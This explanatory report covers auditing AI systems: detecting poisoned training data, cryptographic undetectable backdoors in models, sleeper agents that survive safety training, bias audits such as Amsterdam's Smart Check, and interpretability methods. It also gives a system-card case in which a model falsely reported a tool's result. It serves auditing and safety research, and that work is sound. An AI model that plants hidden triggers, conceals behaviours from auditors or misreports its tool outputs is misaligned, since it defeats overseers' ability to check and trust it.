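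On a test set where half the cases went wrong, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Its warnings would be less reliable on the original test set, where only about 22% of cases went wrong. If it is right equally often about good and bad cases, then out of 1,000 cases it would correctly warn about 153 of the 220 bad ones and wrongly warn about 236 of the 780 good ones. Only about 39% of its warnings would be correct. Such warnings could still be useful for prompting a closer look at the data, but they would be weak grounds for discarding a dataset.

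Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster to decide which examples to remove. Models trained on the filtered data usually misbehaved less on multiple-choice tests, but in longer simulated conversations the difference was too small to be sure of. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a large corpus. The approach also depends on an AI that reads the data, so it would presumably struggle with number lists whose message no reader can find.

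### Tests on the finished model

If the data looks clean, an inspector can still question the model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit could catch models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three such models and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

Two harmless models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. More importantly, nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide what they were doing, which someone planting a backdoor would want to do.

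Concealed behaviour is harder both to find and to remove. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden malicious behaviour, and found that the behaviour survived safety training. A few months later they reported that a *probe*, a simple tool that classifies a model's internal activity, could detect when these models were about to misbehave. However, Anthropic had built the sleeper agents itself, and it is harder to know how well a probe would detect someone else's backdoor. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that researchers can use to compare their methods.

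A finished model can also provide clues to problems in its training data. During the audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model unexpectedly replied in Russian. Another issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words helped trace the replies to malformed fine-tuning data. The tool's output also includes made-up details, so an investigator would have to check any clue against the data itself. The Russian replies were easy to notice, but a backdoor leaves an investigator with nothing to trace until someone triggers it.

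### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is a mathematical limit to what inspection can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds the accuracy acceptable. But the company keeps a secret key, which it uses to sell applicants a service. The service tells them which tiny changes to make, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them. Applicants who don't use the service get the model's ordinary decision.

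One version of this backdoor uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a part to the model that checks the fine details of each application for a valid signature. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. An inspector who lacks the key and can only submit applications has no practical way to find even one application that this model and an honest model would answer differently. The company can do this to any model, although an inspector who looks inside the model might notice the extra part.

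The other version stays hidden even when the bank inspects the inside of the model, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network. These networks contain random numbers that the trainer draws at the start. The company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but it draws numbers that only seem random. The numbers contain a hidden pattern, which the key holder can use to change the model's answers. Even if the bank examines the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its computing time stays manageable as the model gets larger.

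Both results depend on unproved assumptions. The signature version assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time. For the hidden pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, or to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. Cryptographers consider these assumptions reasonable, but a fast method for solving one of the problems would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

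Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector with full access does not extend to the much more complicated networks behind today's language models. It also assumes a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers used in training. Someone who only plants web pages lacks that control, and the researchers think poisoned data would probably leave traces that such an inspector could find. Their result and the 250-document finding therefore don't together show that a stranger can plant an undetectable backdoor.

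The bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It can train the model a little further, but the team shows how to build the signature version so that it survives this. The bank can also add small random changes to every application before the model reads it, which can mask the applicant's own tiny changes. To do this, the bank has to know roughly how large the applicant's changes are. A company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

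The remaining option is to check the training run, including the random numbers. A certified record of the starting numbers isn't enough, because if the company rigged them, the record would contain the rigged numbers. The bank would have to supply the numbers itself, or have several independent servers generate them together, and then get proof that the company followed the training procedure. This only works if the bank can specify the procedure in advance. A bank that hires a company for its expertise as well as its computers usually can't, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

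## Can training data be checked for bias?

Auditors can check training data for bias, but only after somebody has decided what unbiased data would look like. *Bias* here means a gap between the data and a stated target. Data can represent some groups badly even when people collected it in good faith and nobody planted documents in it.

Suppose the software company in Ana's case fine-tuned its model on 1,000 old mortgage files, 120 of them from Hispanic applicants. If 29% of the city's adults are Hispanic, the Hispanic share of the files is 17 percentage points too low to match the population. But it matches the share of mortgage applications if Hispanic residents made 12% of them in those years. An engineer who wants the model to be equally accurate for everyone might ask for 500 files from Hispanic applicants, since 120 may be too few to learn from. People who use these different standards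 can all count the files correctly and still disagree about whether the data is biased.

A check for bias needs a population, a list of groups and a measure. The measure could be the number of files, the share that ended in refusal, or the share in which the old decision was wrong. The law doesn't make the choice easy. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far the numerical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

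### Counting who is represented

Even a simple count can go wrong. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked in 12 public corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. A classifier that estimates from a text's words how likely it is to be in this variety picked out 0.07% of the documents in C4 and 0.007% of those in RedPajama. The paper's target was the make-up of the US population, and both shares fall far short of it.

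Three native speakers of African American Language then read about a thousand of the texts from C4. They found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it had given 90% or more. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or rappers' names. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51% of the texts that did have such features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some of these came from companies that imitated the style on social media. Anyone relying on the classifier alone would have counted the false hits and the imitations as representation.

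*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) counts web text by region and cultural topic. It found some text for every combination it covered, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. For 21% of the combinations, no benchmark (standard test) existed, so a developer would have no ready-made way to check whether a shortage of text had made the model worse.

### Checking the labels

Many fine-tuning datasets attach a label to each example, such as "refuse" for a loan application, and these labels can be biased even if the dataset has the right number of examples from each group. To test for this, an auditor can draw refused applications at random from each group, hide the applicant's group and the old decision, and ask independent reviewers to decide again. If the reviewers overturn 6 out of 100 refusals for white applicants and 15 out of 100 for Hispanic applicants, a model trained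 on the old labels would probably learn to refuse some creditworthy Hispanic applicants.

But the reviewers may share the original staff's prejudices, and some labels have no agreed right answer. The three readers in the African American Language study mostly agreed on whether a text contained features of that variety of English, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a text reinforced a stereotype.

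### What filters remove

An auditor can also count each group's texts before and after the developer cleans the data. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) did this for ten filters that developers had used to select English or "high-quality" text. Web pages rarely come with facts about their authors, so the team collected 10.3 million websites with an "about me" or "about us" page and used software to extract countries, topics and occupations from those pages. It then ran the filters on another page from each site and checked which pages would be removed if a developer dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.

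One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed another test for English. Some pages had English next to Chinese, and others contained names of products or places that the filter misidentified as a foreign language. Differences in topic and length didn't fully explain the gap.

A quality filter modelled on GPT-3's gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to. It removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Training data made from the remaining pages would contain less of what these people write about houses and neighbourhoods.

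Other results were unexpected. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), which they cite, found that GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to US school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. The findings about wealth are compatible because one compares countries and the other compares areas within a country. Developers also apply several filters in a row, so testing each filter alone can't show their combined effect.

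Word lists are a crude filter and can remove some varieties of English more than others. The makers of C4, a dataset of web text, discarded every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Deas and colleagues counted documents in versions of C4 with and without this step. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, about 8%. It reduced the documents that a classifier had marked as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, about 37%. In a separate test of 16 newer filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

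Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) found that the word list used to filter the C4 dataset flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages are far higher than a developer would see in practice, because the team counted only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but the team had chosen many of those sentences because the filters disagreed on them.

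A gap in removal rates doesn't prove that a filter is making mistakes. C4's list also removed many texts that the native speakers considered offensive or stereotyped. To check for mistakes, an auditor would have to read a sample of the text removed from each group, which is only possible if the developer kept that text.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group, and most datasets don't say. An auditor can guess from names, addresses or style of writing, but wrong guesses distort the result. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. The refusal rates then appear to be:

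first group: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

second group: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, although the lender's behaviour is the same. The gap could instead look too large if the auditor guesses wrong more often for people the lender refused.

A better source is an institution that already holds the information. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, examined how the Dutch authorities selected students for checks on their grants. It used data on migration background from the national statistics office to compare groups at several stages, including the risk profile, the manual selection and the students' objections.

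Some organisations leave sensitive fields out of their data because the law forbids them to discriminate on those grounds. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explains why this often fails to prevent discrimination. In its example, a British school trains an admissions model on records from a time when it didn't admit foreigners. The school deletes nationality from the data, but the model still rejects foreign applicants because postcode is closely related to nationality and acts as a *proxy* for it. If the school also deletes nationality from its own records, nobody can measure the difference in admission rates between foreign and other applicants. It would do better to keep nationality out of the model but let an auditor use it for testing.

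Privacy law can limit who runs a bias test. When journalists from Lighthouse Reports audited a welfare model in Amsterdam, European data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. The journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

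### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect records, two reasonable measures of bias can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a welfare office uses a classifier to flag applications for investigation and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. The *base rate*, the share of applications with a serious error, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
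| Applications with a serious error | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Applications without one | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Share of faulty applications missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, so an applicant who did nothing wrong is equally likely to be investigated in either group. But a flag is correct four times out of five in group A and only half the time in group B. An investigator who treats all flags alike will put 160 innocent people under suspicion in group B, compared with 100 in group A.

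The cause is the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of faulty applications that the classifier flags and *f* the share of correct ones that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the classifier catches the same share of errors and flags the same share of correct applications in both groups, but errors are more common in one group, its precision (the share of flagged applications that contain errors) will differ between the groups unless it never flags a correct application. To raise precision in group B to 80% while still catching 80% of the errors, the office would have to reduce the share of correct applications it flags there from 20% to 5%. People with correct applications in group A would then be four times as likely to be investigated as those in group B. More data can make the classifier more accurate and shrink the gaps in both precision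 and wrongful investigations, but somebody has to decide which gap matters more.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make this decision for Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank records or visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them.

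Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of defrauding the childcare benefits system, which used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The whole government resigned over this in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

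The city took almost every precaution experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual characteristics, and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, also lists an assessment of the effects on human rights. Under the procedure it describes, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

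The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

In 2022 the city tested the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first model on four measures:

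| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so no adjustment could have equalised all the measures unless the model stopped making mistakes. The base rates may also be biased, because they depend on what investigators considered suspicious.

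The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

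### A correction that did not last

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, for example, that staff had found 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones worth investigating, which is half of all 200. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, and each of the 40 gets 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. The remaining applications are likewise weighted, at 1.25 for non-Western and 0.83 for Western. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so nationality is no longer linked to suspicion. The city needed to know people's nationality to do this, even though the model never used it.

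The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap between parents and people without children. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure. Improving one measure doesn't always make another worse, though, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

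The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The city's own account, on its research site Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to the city, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. This disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

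The pilot was also small. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22% more women than men. If the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The reversal may have been real, but a pilot this small could easily have left the city unsure whether it was.

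A likelier explanation for the excess of flags is that the cut-off for a flag was too low for real applicants, as Lighthouse Reports suspects. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The classifier in the earlier example shows how much the error rate matters, since its precision is 80% when half of all applications have errors but only 23% when 7% do. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the change in bias.

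The tests before the pilot were still worthwhile, because they uncovered a serious bias before it could affect anyone's benefits. But they measured how the model treated one set of past applicants, and the correction made the results fair for that set. A bad result on past data is a good reason not to launch a system, but a good one justifies at most a small trial in which caseworkers also judge every application independently. Yet the city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still presents the early finding that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process, and does not mention the pilot's results.

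### What the welfare recipients objected to

The people Smart Check would assess had objected to it before any of these results existed. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021 and in March 2022 advised the city to end the experiment. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment.

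Removing variables answered only part of the objection, because the council would have considered the scheme disproportionate even if wrongful flags had been spread evenly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, added that a model could be fair to migrants and to women overall and still treat migrant women unfairly. Groups that combine several traits quickly become too small to test. Dividing the pilot's applicants by two sexes, two nationality groups, three age bands, and whether they have children would make 24 groups with an average of 67 applicants each.

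Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision put caseworkers back in charge of choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own test had found that they were biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

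## Can researchers explain why a neural network produced an output?

Researchers can explain parts of some outputs. They can score how much each input mattered relative to a baseline they choose, and they can sometimes trace a few steps inside the model and confirm them by experiment. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrived at a decision like refusing Ana's mortgage.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

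A fully open model such as Olmo 3 comes with its weights and its *architecture*, the plan of its layers and how they connect. Anyone with enough computing power can use these to calculate exactly how the model processes a prompt. This calculation doesn't explain the output, because most of its quantities aren't labeled with what they represent.

The toy credit model is easy to read because each weight multiplies something familiar, income or debt. Suppose it had a middle layer:

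*h*₁ = 0.6 × income − 0.4 × debt

*h*₂ = 0.3 × income + 0.7 × debt

score = 0.9 × *h*₁ − 0.2 × *h*₂

Perhaps *h*₁ measures something like the ability to repay, and *h*₂ the overall size of someone's finances. These are guesses, and the formulas give the same output even if both are wrong. A real network also changes the numbers between layers, for example by setting negative ones to zero, so nobody can reduce the network to one weight for income and one for debt.

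Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a part called *attention* moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons (small calculating units) then processes each token separately. The numbers the neurons produce for a particular prompt are called *activations*. The architecture specifies how to calculate every activation but not what any of them represents.

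### More concepts than neurons

A network's output would be easier to explain if each neuron represented one thing, and some nearly do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work from 2014 on an image classifier whose early layers detected edges, and work from 2015 on text models with neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things.

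Researchers think this is partly due to *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons are enough to store three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check whether a concept is present, a later layer can multiply the activations by that concept's pattern and add up the results. If the text is only about a mortgage, the activations are (1, 0). The check gives 1 for mortgage and −0.5 for both Spanish and football, and the network can set the negative results to zero. If the text is about a mortgage and in Spanish, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives 0.5 for both and −1 for football. If all three concepts are present, their patterns cancel out to (0, 0) and the network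 can't detect any of them.

Superposition therefore works well as long as few of the concepts occur together, which is true of most concepts in most texts. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 won't learn much, because it reacts to mortgages, Spanish and football.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

An analyst can estimate how much each input contributed to the output without examining the inside of the model. The best-known way to calculate these feature attributions is based on a method the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings fairly among cooperating players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted his method to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

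Suppose a model has two inputs, one for a steady income and one for a large enough deposit, and each is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The model approves an application (output 1) only if both inputs are 1. Ben has both, so the model approves his application.

To calculate the *Shapley values*, the analyst starts from a *baseline*, a set of inputs to compare Ben's with. She changes the inputs to Ben's values one at a time and credits each input with the change in output it causes. She does this in every possible order and averages each input's credits.

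| Baseline (income, deposit) | Order of changes | Credit to income | Credit to deposit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Income first | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Deposit first | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| (1, 0) | Income first | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Deposit first | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | **Average** | **0** | **1** |

The model, the applicant and the method are the same in both halves of the table. With the first baseline, the analyst compares Ben with someone who has neither a steady income nor a deposit. With the second, she compares him with someone who lacks only the deposit, so his income makes no difference. Both sets of scores are correct, but a letter that gave Ben only the scores would leave out the choice of baseline. In practice, analysts often average over a sample of real people instead of using a single baseline, but they still have to choose the sample,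 which could be all applicants or only the successful ones.

The scores can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Suppose Ana has neither a steady income nor a large enough deposit. Compared with a successful applicant, each input gets a score of −0.5. A bigger deposit alone would not change the decision, but the score might lead her to think it would get her halfway to an approval. The Austrian credit ruling suggested telling a customer how far different data would have changed the result, which would help Ana more.

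Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because the analyst needs the model's output for every combination of changed and unchanged inputs. For 20 inputs, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has far too many to run, so software estimates the values from a sample of them.

### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Even when a model has only one input, Shapley values don't show how a small change in that input would affect the output. Suppose a model uses only income, and its score is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at Ana's. Shapley values always add up to the total difference from the baseline, so income gets 0.5. The score might keep rising above Ana's income, or it might have peaked just below her income and already be falling. The attribution is 0.5 in both cases, so Ana can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help her.

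In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Shapley values meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to small changes in an input.

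This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for most real models. But an analyst who has only the scores can't rule out that hers is a bad case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help Ana, the bank could raise the figure in her application and run the model again.

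In 2022 Tessa Han and colleagues showed that several popular attribution methods all approximate the complicated model with a simple one in some region around the input. They also proved that no single method can be the most accurate for every region. An analyst who chooses a method therefore also chooses which variations on Ana's application the explanation should be accurate for.

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019. She argued that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model, and that organisations should instead use simple models for serious decisions. This is often good advice when the data is a table of figures such as income and debt. Amsterdam took a similar approach with Smart Check, which used 15 characteristics with readable weights, but no one knows how to build a chatbot that way.

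### From neurons to features

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers look inside the model instead. They often start by undoing superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a simpler network trained on the model's activations. It learns a large collection of patterns and must reproduce each set of activations by adding up only a few of those patterns. In the example with two neurons, it should learn the three patterns and describe (0.5, 0.87) as the sum of the mortgage and Spanish patterns.

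Researchers call these patterns inside the model *features*, although in feature attribution a feature is an input. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and, depending on the design, either penalises it for using many features or sets a fixed limit on how many it can use. One public autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features and uses at most 16 of them for each token.

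A new feature has no name, so a person or another language model reads texts in which it is active and writes a label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares labels on a scale where 1 means they have the same meaning. Paraphrases of one label scored about 0.94. Labels for the same feature scored about 0.85 when different models wrote them and 0.84 when they were based on different collections of text. A label like "financial risk" therefore depends partly on who wrote it and which texts they read.

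Researchers may not always need autoencoders to explain a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 ordinary neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, and an explanation made of autoencoder features was no more compact. Other researchers had measured each block's output, after the model has mixed its neurons together, which made explanations about 100 times as large. An explanation of a model's internals therefore depends on the units the researcher chooses, much as a Shapley value depends on the baseline.

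### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features active for one prompt and how much each contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building these graphs, which has four main steps.

1. **Replace.** Researchers train a set of features to do the work of the model's neurons. In a test on an 18-layer model, this replacement picked the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts, not counting tokens that were easy to predict. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add corrections for whatever the replacement gets wrong, and they copy the attention patterns from the original. The two models then give exactly the same output for that prompt.
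2. **Trace.** A program multiplies each feature's activation by the strength of its connection to each later feature. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.6, "say Austin" receives 1.8 in total.
3. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of features can remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand.
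4. **Test.** The researchers go back to the original model, weaken or strengthen some features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The corrections make the replacement model's output match the original's, but they don't make the replacement work the same way.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin

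In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest commercial model. Their replacement had 30 million features. They gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

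The graph had a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised the sentence would not be expected to give California's capital.

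The team also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Changing them affected the rhyme only when the team did so at the line break. The model had apparently chosen a possible ending before writing the line. The team found such features in about half the poems it studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement may have missed the features.

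Those examples were successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. The estimate is rough and depends on which prompts they chose, so the success rate for mortgage files could be different. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

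Another gap is that the graphs include the information that attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves that information rather than something else. In Ana's case, a graph might show that her neighbourhood contributed to the refusal, but not why the model used her neighbourhood rather than her savings.

### Larger models in 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was using attribution graphs to check a much larger model before its release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a software tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Some active features were related to deception, so the testers suspected that the model was lying.

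The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 91" from that calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. However, features related to deception became active just after the model gave the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive anyone but had detected the mismatch afterwards. An audit of the answers alone would have found the false report but couldn't have shown whether the deception was planned.

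Graphs are slow to read, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that interpreting them takes trained researchers. The company's newer tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. A better reconstruction means the text must have captured more of the information in the activations.

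This training doesn't require the text to be true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a specific source that the passage didn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. They could check this only for statements about the prompt, because there is no text to compare with a statement about what the model was "thinking".

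Experiments can test some of those statements too. The team took the tool's description of the couplet about the rabbit, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and converted the edited description back into activations. Given these activations, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of its attempts. The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, although the edit did not work reliably.

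*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*. For each token a model can produce, the lens finds the internal pattern that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. During some safety tests, the lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" that were not in the model's answer. It only covers concepts that fit into a single token, so a phrase like "disparate impact" would need an extended version.

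Other researchers have tried to make the graphs cover more text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds them from whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, the researchers asked a model questions, each about one paragraph of its system prompt. That paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than it was for a neutral question. An engineer at the software company could use such a graph to look for the instruction behind a refusal, though real instructions may not correspond so clearly to questions.

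### Would another graph give another explanation?

Researchers who analyse the same behaviour twice may get different results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports repeated runs of one method for finding *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a task. The runs differed only in their random starting point, but the circuits they found overlapped by only about 20%, though that is much more than chance would produce. When the researchers made the method look for alternatives, it found circuits that overlapped less and did the task about as well. So if a regulator asks for the mechanism behind a decision, there may not be a single one.

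However, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that attribution graphs for a concept share a core of features across different prompts. This is compatible with the earlier finding because this study varied the prompts, while the earlier one varied the search for a circuit.

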